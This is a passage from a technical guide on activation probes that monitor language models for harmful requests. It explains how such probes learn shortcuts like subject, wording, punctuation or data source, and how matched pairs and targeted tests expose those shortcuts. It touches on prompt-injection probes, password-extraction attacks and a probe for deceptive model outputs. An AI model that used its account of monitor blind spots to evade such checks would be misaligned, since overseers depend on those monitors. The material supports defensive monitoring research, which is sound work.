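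Unlike Wang and colleagues, Llorente-Saguer also removed punctuation from the end of every prompt. Llorente-Saguer reports that all the AdvBench prompts ended with punctuation, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts, so a classifier that checked only the final character had an AUROC above 0.99. If the copies used by Wang and colleagues had the same difference, their AdvBench probes could have succeeded just by detecting a full stop. But punctuation can't explain most of their findings, because the HarmBench prompts, like the Alpaca prompts, lacked final punctuation, and their HarmBench probes failed in the same way on cleaned prompts.

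#### A test that may be too easy

The two papers also appear to disagree about XSTest. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that probes almost perfectly ranked harmful prompts from other collections above XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
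| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

In every case, the probes were slightly better at telling harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones than from Alpaca's, which is odd because XSTest's harmless prompts are designed to look harmful. XSTest's short questions may differ from the harmful collections in phrasing or length, and a probe could use those differences without recognising harm. Tsatsos's test rules out much of this possibility because it takes both harmless and harmful prompts from XSTest, where the wording is similar.

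#### What the probe doesn't need

Llorente-Saguer provides good evidence that these probes don't depend on the model's tendency to refuse. The paper tests them on "abliterated" models, whose makers had removed an internal direction responsible for refusal. AUROC stayed within 0.003 of the result for the corresponding instruction-tuned model, so the probes could still separate the prompts without that direction.

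How a probe reads the activations also affects what it detects. Across four instruction-tuned models, the direction found using the maximum across the prompt was about 73 degrees from the one found at the last token of the formatted chat, though both had high AUROC. Position and format also had a large effect on detection rates. At a 1% false positive rate, last-token probes caught 69.3% of harmful prompts from the raw text and 90.8% with the chat format. Finding a shortcut in one probe therefore doesn't establish that another probe on the same model uses it.

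Llorente-Saguer's measurements also weaken one argument in *False Sense of Security*. Wang and colleagues plotted activations along the directions in which the activations varied most, and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions clustered together. But Llorente-Saguer found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly perpendicular (about 82 degrees) to the direction of greatest variation among harmless prompts. A plot like Wang's could therefore miss a difference that a probe would find.

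### Words and features that probes respond to

Results for individual words are more mixed. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) listed the words that their 55 probes, mentioned earlier, scored highest in 300 new prompts. Some were at least loosely related to the category, such as "terrorism" for weapons and "hacked" for tax planning. Others were plainly irrelevant. The word "the" scored 0.94 out of 1 for both weapons and data theft, and place names such as Halifax and Fairfield scored almost as high.

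This isn't surprising, since each probe had only 20 prompts. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, but holding out a tenth of 20 prompts leaves only two for testing. If the researchers split the data by token instead, words from the same prompt could have appeared in both training and test data. On 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems, the combined probes averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for giving every prompt the same label.

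Fomin used a more systematic method to find features that depend on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, supplied the inputs for a linear classifier. Fomin then retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and calculated how much of each feature's weight remained:

*retention = lowest (weight without one dataset ÷ original weight)*

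If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.1, so the classifier relied on that feature mostly because of that dataset. Across the models tested, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. One type of shortcut identifies a dataset, for example by the formatting of emails in a collection of ordinary business messages.

#### One signal or many?

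Researchers have also disagreed about whether harmfulness depends on a single direction in the activations. Shah and colleagues removed the direction each probe had learned, trained a new probe on what remained, and again found high accuracy. When Llorente-Saguer tried something similar, AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 across four models.

The results may differ because the two experiments removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the direction between the average harmful and average harmless activations. This makes the two averages identical, so any linear probe gives both classes the same average score on the data used to calculate the averages. Shah and colleagues removed the direction of the probe's weights. This direction is usually somewhat different from the one between the averages, so removing it leaves part of the gap between the averages for the next probe to use.

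### The same problem outside harmful requests

Probes for prompt injection have a similar weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that such probes can reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. The researchers tested probes on the same point in a conversation without the injection, and on harmless text formatted like the attack. Probes trained in the standard way flagged most of these harmless cases.

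## How can paired examples separate intent from subject matter?

With most of the datasets behind these failures, a probe could fit the labels without distinguishing harm from the subject or phrasing that went with it. Matched pairs are the most direct remedy, because a probe can't tell the two texts apart by the subject, vocabulary, length or format they share.

In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the phishing request had the activation (2, 0.5) and the staff handout had (2, −0.5), where the first number depends on the subject. If the training data is just this pair, subtracting the allowed activation from the disallowed one gives weights of (0, 1), so the subject does not affect the score. With a recipe as the allowed example, the weights were (4, 1).

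A dataset also needs ordinary text, which can make the probe rely on subject matter again. If half of the allowed examples are handouts and half are recipes, their average activation is (0, −0.5) and the weights become (2, 1). The handout then scores 3.5, much closer to the phishing request (4.5) than to the recipe (−4.5). The developer can avoid this by averaging the differences within pairs instead of taking the difference between the class averages. Logistic regression with a very small penalty would also give a multiple of (0, 1) here, although real activations have thousands of noisy dimensions and rarely produce such a clean result.

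### What can differ within a pair

The pairs below follow the earlier three-rule phishing policy, which allows explanations and mock messages for an organisation's own staff.

| What decides the label | Allowed | Disallowed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Write an email from the IT desk that asks for a password. We'll send it to our own staff in this year's security exercise." | "Write an email from the IT desk that asks for a password. We'll send it to our rival's staff to get into their accounts." |
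| Specificity of the help | "Explain how a fake parcel email gets people to type in a password." | "Write a fake parcel email that gets people to type in a password." |
| Surrounding conversation | The user asks for a mock email for a staff exercise, then adds "Now make it sound more urgent." | The user asks for a fake bank email to get a neighbour's password, then adds "Now make it sound more urgent." |

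In the purpose pair, both requests have 24 words and the first 17 are identical. The specificity pair is just as closely matched, but a dataset full of such pairs would train a probe to flag "write" and pass "explain". The developer also needs allowed requests to write something, such as a warning poster, and disallowed requests to explain something, such as what to put in each line of a fake parcel email.

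In the conversation pair, the last message is the same in both versions. Its activations still differ, because a language model's activations for each token depend on the text before it. A developer can therefore train the probe only on the tokens that the two conversations share.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design to detect deception. The researchers took 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, so the model could still finish it truthfully or deceptively. They preceded each statement with an instruction that described the assistant as honest or deceptive. They trained the probe only on the shortened statement, because the instruction reveals the label.

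A probe could still learn that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier even if the instruction's tokens are left out, because the model carries information forward from them. Varying the wording of the earlier messages from pair to pair makes this less likely. The researchers also relied more on tests with other kinds of data than on held-out statements from the same set.

### When the label depends on who asks

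"Check our shop's login page for weaknesses" could come from the shop's owner or from someone who only claims to work there. Identical text produces identical activations, so a probe must give both requests the same score. If the dataset contains ten copies of this request, three labelled disallowed and seven allowed, the best a probe can do is give each copy a 30% probability of being disallowed.

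*The Entanglement Wall* expresses the problem as a formula:

*H = h(T, I, C)*

The label *H* depends on the text *T*, the person's intent *I* and the context *C*, which includes the person's role and authorisation. In his paper, Dominik Schwarz considered authorisation only when a request mentioned it. His rule was to label a request "uncertain" if he couldn't determine the action, target, authorisation or likely effect.

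A developer can sometimes put the missing fact into the text. If a company offers a model only to its verified security staff, it can state this in the system prompt, and the developer can pair conversations that differ only in the system prompt. This works only if the company controls that prompt, because any user can type the same claim.

Otherwise, the system should make the decision outside the probe. It can check the account's records and apply a different threshold or response to approved users, while the probe's training data follows the rule for unverified users. Schwarz similarly recommends using authenticated evidence of authorisation and warns against letting a high score alone override trusted context.

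McKenzie and colleagues encountered this problem with their high-stakes probes. Looking up a share price is usually routine, but they considered it high-stakes when an AI agent supplies live trading information for a financial company. Some examples in a test dataset depended on facts about the deployment that the system prompt didn't fully describe, and the probes missed many of the high-stakes cases in that dataset.

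### Where the method came from, and when it fails

Matched pairs became popular in language research in 2020. Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change a text as little as possible so that its correct label flipped, then trained classifiers on both the original and edited versions, a combination known as counterfactually augmented data. In the same year, Gardner and colleagues used expert-designed edits to fill systematic gaps in test data, and called the results contrast sets. The case for using such edits in tests has held up better than the case for training on them.

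*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains one way the training can fail. Suppose a picture caption says a woman's two children are eating pizza. The statement "The two children are eating" follows from it, and an editor makes the statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on such pairs learns to check the verb. The pairs give no evidence that "two" matters, because the word is the same in both versions, even though changing it to "three" would also make the statement false.

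To test this, Joshi and He sorted edits by type and trained a language model on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. After training on edits that inserted words, the model was 79% accurate on new insertions but only 55% accurate on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data was 75% accurate on the insertions and 69% accurate on the negation edits. Training on more types of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

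The same could happen with phishing data if the examples in every pair differ in purpose. The probe might learn to detect staff exercises and ignore the difference between explaining a fake email and writing one. The developer can guard against this by adding the type of difference to the coverage grid and checking that every rule has pairs of several types.

Even varied edits may not be worth the effort. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples improved performance on new data, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did. The edited examples could also make models less robust on especially difficult examples.

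This result may not carry over to safety data. The study used SNLI, in which every caption comes with a true, a possible and a false statement, so each subject already appeared with all three labels. When nearly every text about phishing in a dataset is disallowed, there is a stronger link between topic and label for edited pairs to correct.

The edits can also be larger than the minimum needed. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make larger changes to film reviews. Sentiment classifiers trained on these reviews did better in most tests on other datasets than classifiers trained on the human-written edits from Kaushik and colleagues. Classifiers trained on the human edits still did better on tests made up of human edits. It therefore makes sense to include looser pairs in the training data and keep the closest pairs for testing.

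### Do pairs improve safety probes?

*The Entanglement Wall* provides the most direct evidence. Language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and Schwarz reviewed every candidate and kept 450 pairs, in four sets. He compared training on two broad collections, AdvBench and Alpaca, with training on the pairs. The table shows the results for his main set of 70 pairs. When he trained on these pairs, he always tested on pairs left out of training.

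| Training data | Classifier | AUROC on the 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Probe based on average activations | 0.701–0.860 |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Logistic regression probe | 0.799–0.893 |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Word frequencies only | 0.535 |
| Matched pairs | Probes of three kinds | 0.980–0.995 |
| Matched pairs | Word frequencies only | 0.955 |

The broadly trained probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on other AdvBench prompts and harmless prompts from XSTest. But when Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts, a broadly trained probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs. By contrast, probes trained on the 70 pairs also did well on two of the other sets, with an AUROC between 0.930 and 0.982.

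Pairing may not explain all of the improvement. Unlike the broadly trained probes, the probes trained on pairs used the chat format, and they read the activations at a different position. Another type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 after training on about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, with none of the pairs included. Its training method also took account of how the activations normally vary. More varied data and a better method may therefore provide much of the benefit. However, with a threshold chosen on its own data, this probe flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless requests in the 70 pairs.

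A classifier that used only word frequencies could barely separate the twins after training on broad data, but it reached 0.955 after training on other pairs. The same words must therefore recur on one side of many pairs. Some of this repetition is legitimate, since twins have to differ somewhere and verbs such as "analyse" may describe the decisive difference. But a probe could have reached much of its high AUROC by learning these words.

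Schwarz also had GPT-5.6 Sol review the pairs. Its labels matched his for 94% of individual requests. It rated the two requests in a pair as sharing a topic in 93% of its assessments, but as having the same form in only 72%. Even pairs that a person has checked one by one can therefore differ in more than the detail that is meant to separate them.

#### Training on the contrast

Contrastive Intent Probing, the paired training method from *The Illusion of Intent*, did substantially better than standard probes on harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. The method is worth trying, but the paper calls the experiment a "preliminary pilot study", and there is little evidence yet that it would work on real traffic.

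A common way to train on contrasts is to penalise the probe unless the disallowed twin scores higher than the allowed one by some margin *m*:

*loss = max(0, m − (disallowed score − allowed score))*

If the subject adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, it cancels out when they are compared. But comparing requests only within each pair can leave the developer without a usable threshold. Suppose the disallowed and allowed requests score 9 and 7 in a pair about banking, and 4 and 2 in a pair about parcels. Any threshold that catches the disallowed parcel request also flags the allowed banking request.

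Schwarz's results show the same problem. His broadly trained probe on Qwen 2.5 32B scored the harmful request higher in 65 of the 70 pairs. But when he chose a threshold using some pairs and tested it on others, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was about 23%. A contrastive loss therefore needs to be combined with an ordinary classification loss, which compares scores across subjects.

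### Generating pairs from single rules

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so He and colleagues automated it for chemistry with the pipeline described earlier, which combines single rules, personas and situations. They took the situations from a published classification of persuasion techniques. For every combination, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained only to be helpful wrote a harmful request and a harmless scientific question.

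With *R* rules, *P* personas and *S* situations, the number of requests is:

*2 × R × P × S*

For example, 20 rules, 15 personas and 10 situations make 3,000 combinations. The model would write one disallowed and one allowed request for each, for a total of 6,000. A phishing version might combine the rule against posing as a bank with a bookkeeper who writes in short sentences and says her manager has approved the request.

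This design's main strength is that every persona and situation appears equally often with both labels, so the probe can't use a claim to be a professor, for instance, to predict the label. This balance lasts only if the developer keeps both requests in each combination. If the generator refuses to write some of the harmful requests, or a filter removes them, some personas may appear mostly with the allowed label.

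The weakness is that the harmless question only has to be on a "related" topic, so the two requests can use quite different words. That may be one reason the team's best chemistry probe did almost perfectly when the allowed examples were exam questions but much worse when they were real users' questions. The study mainly compares types of probe and activations, so its results don't show how much the pairing helped.

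A developer could get closer pairs by asking the generator to edit the harmful request instead of writing a new question, keeping the persona, situation and length the same. A second model could then check that the two versions differ only in the details that determine whether the rule allows the request, and an expert could review a sample.

### Checking generated pairs for unwanted cues

McKenzie and colleagues checked their data for such cues in unusual detail. When they first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They then split the task into steps. GPT-4o first wrote a pair of situations of similar length, with the same general subject and the same kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible.

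The pairs were still only loosely matched. In one about teachers, students and the environment, the high-stakes message asks how a community can stop a chemical plant from dumping waste. The low-stakes message asks how a teacher can revive interest in a composting project. Both writers sound anxious, but a probe could tell the messages apart because only one is about pollution. A closer low-stakes match might ask for help with a school report about waste that a plant dumped decades ago.

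To check for confounding words, the team trained a classifier on word counts. It was 88.9% accurate on the training data. Words such as "safety", "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. The team then removed the examples with the most confounding words, but it is unclear whether they measured the 88.9% before or after doing so. If they measured it after, words alone could still predict most of the labels.

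The team also tested a classifier based on word statistics on their six outside datasets, and it did much worse than the probe. The probe had therefore learned something that transferred better than word frequencies. It could still have relied on a broader shortcut, such as an alarmed tone, which people can express in many ways.

The team also tested length, tone and style in the same way as languages. For example, they trained probes on angry messages and tested them on polite ones, and again found no significant effect on accuracy. But the dataset included both high-stakes and low-stakes messages of every variety, so tone was of little use in predicting the label. The test shows that the probe stays accurate on a new tone, but it doesn't show that the probe would not rely on tone if most angry messages were high-stakes.

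The training messages also varied less in length than the outside data. They had between about 20 and 200 words, while one outside dataset averaged about 800 tokens. The probes raised false alarms on very short social media posts such as "What's the schedule?"

The researchers also labelled 20 examples from each outside dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On a dataset with many culturally specific references, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time. A probe's errors on such examples may occur as much because the concept is unclear as because the probe relies on a shortcut.

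### Shortcuts that pairs can create

Phrases that make a request sound legitimate, such as the earlier "for a training course", are an obvious risk. To balance such a phrase, the developer crosses it with both labels:

| | Mentions a training course | Doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | "For a training course, write a quiz on spotting fake bank emails." | "Write a quiz on spotting fake bank emails." |
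| Disallowed | "For a training course, write a fake bank email that will get me my neighbour's password." | "Write a fake bank email that will get me my neighbour's password." |

All four combinations are necessary. Without the allowed request that doesn't mention a course, for example, the probe could learn that a harmless request needs a justification, and flag harmless requests that don't give one.

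The generator's style can also reveal the label, which is a form of source confounding. This happens if one model writes the disallowed requests and another writes the allowed ones, or if the disallowed requests are synthetic and the allowed ones come from real users. The developer can use several generators and have each write both twins of a pair, then leave one generator's texts out of training and test whether the probe still works on them.

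In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) had only a few real examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, so they used a language model to generate more for their spam and honesty probes. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but generating too many made the probes worse, possibly because the generator's style came to predict the label. Adding a similar share of synthetic text to the other class would test this explanation.

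Length is easier to check. Allowed requests are often longer because the writer adds a reason, such as an upcoming exercise. If the allowed request is longer in 80% of pairs, a rule that flags the shorter one is right for those pairs. The developer can give the generator a target length for both requests, then check that classifying by length alone gives an AUROC close to 0.5.

Harmless twins can also be too easy to tell apart from the disallowed requests. If the disallowed request asks for a fake bank email and its twin asks about the bank's opening hours, the pair shares a subject, but a probe learns little about the policy from it. To find such pairs, the developer can train a word-frequency classifier on some of the data and use it to score the rest. Pairs whose scores differ widely are good candidates for rewriting. Someone then needs to recheck the labels, because moving an allowed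 request closer to the policy's boundary can make it disallowed.

The developer should also keep both twins, and any translations or paraphrases of them, in the same data split. If only the allowed twin is in the training data, the probe has no contrasting example and may learn that the subject itself is allowed. The test data then contains a near copy with the opposite label, so the score may be too low. Separating translations or paraphrases of the same example can make the score too high, because a probe that has memorised one version can recognise the other.

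The two requests in a pair aren't independent, so 70 pairs provide less information than 140 unrelated requests. Schwarz therefore resampled whole pairs rather than individual requests when he estimated the uncertainty of his AUROC results on the pairs. Treating every request as independent could make the estimates look more or less certain than they are.

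## How can you test whether a probe only flags dangerous subjects?

Training on matched pairs doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned the policy, and an ordinary test set can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A developer therefore needs tests on which a subject detector and a probe that follows the policy would give different results. The table lists seven, roughly from least to most effort.

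| Check | What it requires | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Texts and labels | A word-count classifier does about as well as the probe |
| False positive rate by subject | A subject tag for each text | The probe flags most allowed texts on the policy's subject |
| AUROC within one subject | Both labels within that subject | The result is close to 0.5 |
| Matched pairs | Pairs that someone has written and checked | The probe flags both texts in a pair |
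| Changed key words | Edited texts with rechecked labels | The score follows the word although the label stays the same |
| Leaving out a subject or source | A newly trained probe for each one | The probe does much worse on what the developer left out |
| Control task | Arbitrary labels and several training runs | The probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels |

### Start with a classifier that sees only words

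The easiest check is to train a word-count classifier on the training texts and run it on the test texts. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.98 and the probe reaches 0.99, the test set is too easy to show whether the probe detects anything beyond wording. The probe may still have learned more, so this result alone doesn't prove that it relies on wording.

If the probe does much better than the word-count classifier, it must be using something that word counts miss, but that could still be the subject. A probe might detect that "a note from payroll that gets Maria to type in her password" is about stolen passwords, even though the request never mentions phishing, and might also flag a handout on the same subject. To check for this, the developer can ask a language model only whether each text is about phishing and use the yes-or-no answer as a score. If these answers give about the same AUROC as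 the probe, the test set can't show that the probe detects anything beyond the subject.

Even simpler baselines are worth running, such as a prompt's length or final punctuation mark. Llorente-Saguer also tried perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt's wording is under the language model. On every model, perplexity had an AUROC below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, so odd wording couldn't explain why the study's probes did much better.

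### Break the results down by subject

If the developer tags each allowed text with its subject, they can use the existing scores to calculate a false positive rate for each subject. An average can hide large differences. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a detector called HERALD, running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrongly flagged an average of 1.2% of prompts across seven harmless datasets. It flagged no school maths problems or coding tasks, but 5.3% of Alpaca's everyday instructions. None of the seven datasets consists of prompts chosen to look harmful, so these rates don't show how often HERALD would flag something like the phishing handout.

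Comparing a probe's false positive rate on a subject with its true positive rate on the same subject helps show whether it relies on a topic shortcut. A high false positive rate alone isn't proof, because any classifier makes more mistakes near the policy's boundary. If a probe flags 95% of phishing requests and 90% of allowed texts about phishing, it's mostly detecting the subject. If it instead flags 10% of the allowed texts, it can usually tell the two apart, though it may still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

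#### AUROC within one subject

The AUROC within a subject makes the same comparison without depending on a threshold. Suppose every disallowed text is about phishing, and so is a share *q* of the allowed texts. A detector that reads only the subject ranks each disallowed text above the allowed texts on other subjects and ties it with the rest:

*AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2*

If 10% of the allowed texts are about phishing, the AUROC is 0.95, as it was for the earlier probe that detected only the topic. If only 1% are, the same detector's AUROC rises to 0.995. Among the texts about phishing, the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because every comparison is a tie.

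For any probe, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

*overall AUROC = (1 − q) × AUROC against other subjects + q × AUROC within the subject*

The table shows the overall AUROC for probes that separate phishing requests perfectly from texts on other subjects.

| AUROC within the subject | Overall, if *q* = 10% | Overall, if *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
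| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *q* = 1%, a probe that detects only the subject has an AUROC 0.005 below that of a perfect probe. A probe could even rank every allowed text about phishing above every disallowed one and still have an overall AUROC of 0.99.

A high AUROC within a subject still doesn't prove that the probe follows the policy. If the disallowed texts are mostly about banks and the allowed ones mostly about parcels, the probe can use that difference instead. Rerunning the text-only baseline on this subject alone can reveal such cues.

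You can't run this check on many public collections because they contain only one label. David and Fomin could calculate a within-collection AUROC for only 4 of their 13 collections. For all nine collections that contained attacks, they instead compared the attacks with the same pool of harmless prompts, but a probe could again score higher by detecting differences between sources.

#### How the choice of allowed texts changes the result

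The harder set of biology conversations from He and colleagues shows how much the allowed texts can affect a comparison between probes. The table gives the log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B for SC-TopK and the rolling attention probe, the design Google DeepMind selected for its further experiments.

| Probe | Attacks and general chat | Violating and non-violating biology conversations |
|---|---|---|
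| Rolling attention | 93.41% | 19.58% |
| SC-TopK | 96.00% | 68.29% |

The probes' scores differ by less than 3 points on the first dataset and by almost 49 points on the second. Random scores would give about 2%, so the rolling attention probe did better than chance on the biology conversations. However, it caught few violations at low false positive rates. A developer who tested only against general chat would have had little reason to prefer either probe.

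We can't attribute the whole drop to the shared subject, because the violations also differ between the datasets, and those in the second may be harder to detect. The second dataset is also internal, so outsiders can't check how many of its labels are debatable.

The chemistry results from He and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because the disallowed examples stayed the same. Two of the allowed sets also came from the same collection of real user conversations, one about chemistry and the other about other topics. The next table compares four of the six probes on Llama 3.1, again by log-space AUROC, and adds a set of school and college science questions.

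| Probe | User chats on other subjects | User chats about chemistry | Science exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 55.74% | 30.55% | 74.86% |
| Softmax | 83.81% | 65.84% | 78.29% |
| Rolling attention | 77.04% | 64.39% | 96.36% |
| SC-TopK | 87.63% | 68.00% | 99.87% |

All six probes did 5 to 25 points worse when the allowed chats were about chemistry. This is good evidence that the subject made allowed texts harder to separate from disallowed ones. The subject may not be the only cause, because the team found the chemistry chats by searching for technical terms, and those chats could differ in other ways.

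The exam questions are also about science, yet five of the six probes handled them better than they handled chats about unrelated subjects. The exam format probably makes the questions easy to recognise as harmless. The allowed texts in this check therefore need to resemble the disallowed ones in form as well as subject.

### Score both texts in each matched pair

The developer can test the probe on matched pairs and count a pair as correct only if the probe flags the disallowed text and passes the allowed one. A probe that only detects the subject gives both texts the same result, so it gets half of the individual texts right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

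Schwarz's broadly trained probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged all but one of the harmless requests in his 70 main pairs, so by this measure it classified at most one pair correctly.

You can also count how often the disallowed text scores higher than its twin. If it usually does but no single threshold works well for all the pairs, as with Schwarz's probe on Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe probably detects the relevant difference but also responds strongly to the subject. If the disallowed text scores higher only about half the time, changing the threshold won't help.

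Good results on pairs show only that the probe can handle the kinds of difference in those pairs. The developer can therefore report results separately for each kind and check that a word-count classifier trained on other pairs doesn't do as well.

### Change the words but keep the label

Adding a key word for a dangerous subject to harmless text can reveal false alarms. For example, a probe that flags "Write a crossword clue for the word 'phishing'" but passes the same request with "gardening" is responding to the word. Rewriting a disallowed request without its key words can reveal misses. In both cases, someone needs to check that the edited text makes sense and that its label is still correct.

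He and colleagues ran a large test of the first kind with the 448 innocent prompts mentioned earlier, which put about 64 biology terms into 12 neutral contexts.

Every probe had a lower AUROC on this test than on the ordinary biology data, and a fine-tuned language model also did worse by a similar amount. Sensitivity to keywords is therefore not limited to small probes, and replacing a probe with a larger classifier may not solve the problem. SC-TopK beat the probe design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* by 1.53 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 points on Qwen3, but came second overall on both models.

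The team kept only the prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent, which probably made the test easier. They discarded about 40% of the 768 combinations of 64 terms and 12 contexts, including any harmless prompts that the model rated as slightly suspicious. Even so, the probes did worse on the prompts that remained.

However, the keywords may not explain the whole drop. The prompts are also much shorter than typical conversations in the biology data, which could affect the scores. The team could have separated the two causes by putting ordinary words into the same 12 contexts. If the probe also gave "translate this sentence about geraniums" a high score, the problem would be the format. The results are also AUROCs, which don't measure how many of the 448 prompts a probe would flag at a particular threshold.

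#### Find the words that raise the score

He and colleagues also looked at scores for individual tokens in harmless texts. They converted each score into the share of disallowed examples that the probe would miss if that score were the threshold, which makes it easier to see how serious a false alarm is. Suppose a novelist asks for help naming an invented disease, and one suggested name gets a score that corresponds to 40%. To avoid flagging the request, the developer would have to set the threshold so high that the probe missed at least 40% of disallowed examples.

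In two requests of this kind, the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* raised false alarms because of the disease names, while SC-TopK did not. The team chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often either probe makes this mistake. Token scores can also be misleading, because a jump at one word may reflect the whole sentence up to that point.

### Leave out a subject or source

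If every subject in the test data also appears in training, a probe may succeed by memorizing what was allowed for each one. To check for this, the developer can leave one subject out of training and test the probe on it. For example, if a phishing dataset covers messages about banks, parcels, payroll and tax, the developer can remove all the tax examples, both allowed and disallowed, train a new probe on the rest, and test it on the examples that were removed.

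If the probe flags the fake tax emails and passes the tax handouts, it has learned a distinction that carries over to tax. If it flags both, it has probably learned to detect phishing as a subject. If it passes both, it may have relied on words like "bank" and "parcel". The training set still needs some phishing examples. Without them, the probe has no way to learn that the policy forbids phishing, so missing those requests wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut.

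Leaving out a whole source works the same way and tests for source confounding. In Fomin's experiment, the effect varied widely between datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B for the six datasets that came with an official test set.

| Dataset | Share of malicious prompts | Source included in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
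| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences don't mean much. But the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when it hadn't trained on any, compared with under 1% when it had. It flagged only 0.4% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly, even when that dataset was left out of training. A company whose users mostly paste in emails would therefore see a very different rate of false flags from one whose users ask general questions.

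The cause of a large drop is unclear, since the new source may contain unfamiliar attacks or need a different threshold. A small drop can also be misleading. Fomin warns that the test underestimates the problem when several sources were built in similar ways, because leaving one out then changes little. He also checked for near-duplicates across datasets, which would put almost the same prompt in both the training and test data.

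Results for one model may not apply to another. Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset left out of training, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test after changing the underlying model. This is quick for a linear probe, since Fomin reports that each training run takes minutes once the activations are available.

### Train on arbitrary labels

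A control task tests whether a probe can do well even when its labels are meaningless. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where they applied it to probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random label and used it wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, because the labels have nothing to do with grammar.

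They then calculated the probe's selectivity:

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real labels and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy might come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is a reason to prefer a linear probe, or at least to be more careful with a complex one.

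High selectivity is much less informative for a safety probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the activations contain the target property. But a probe that detects only the subject can also be highly selective. Suppose it gets 99% accuracy on a dataset in which nearly all phishing texts are disallowed, and 60% on random labels. Its selectivity is 39 points, and a probe that follows the policy could get the same result. The control task shows that neither probe relies mainly on memorisation, but not which one follows the policy.

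The method itself has also drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the original control task. If 5% of the test words are new and the table guesses the most common label for them, which is wrong 80% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the language model had random weights. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes it harder to interpret.

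This idea would be more useful here if the developer shuffled the labels within each subject instead of assigning them completely at random. If 90% of the phishing texts were labeled disallowed before, 90% still are, but the labels no longer depend on what the texts ask for. A probe trained on these labels can learn which subjects are usually disallowed, but not the policy. The developer then tests it on the real labels. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and the normal probe reaches 0.96, the subject alone can account for nearly all of the normal probe's performance. It's best to average the results over many shuffles, as with the shuffled labels in the OLMo study.

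### Public tests of alarming but allowed prompts

Public benchmarks can save some of the work of writing hard negatives. Most of them measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but a developer can run a probe on the same prompts and count how many it flags. XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, is still the usual choice in 2026.

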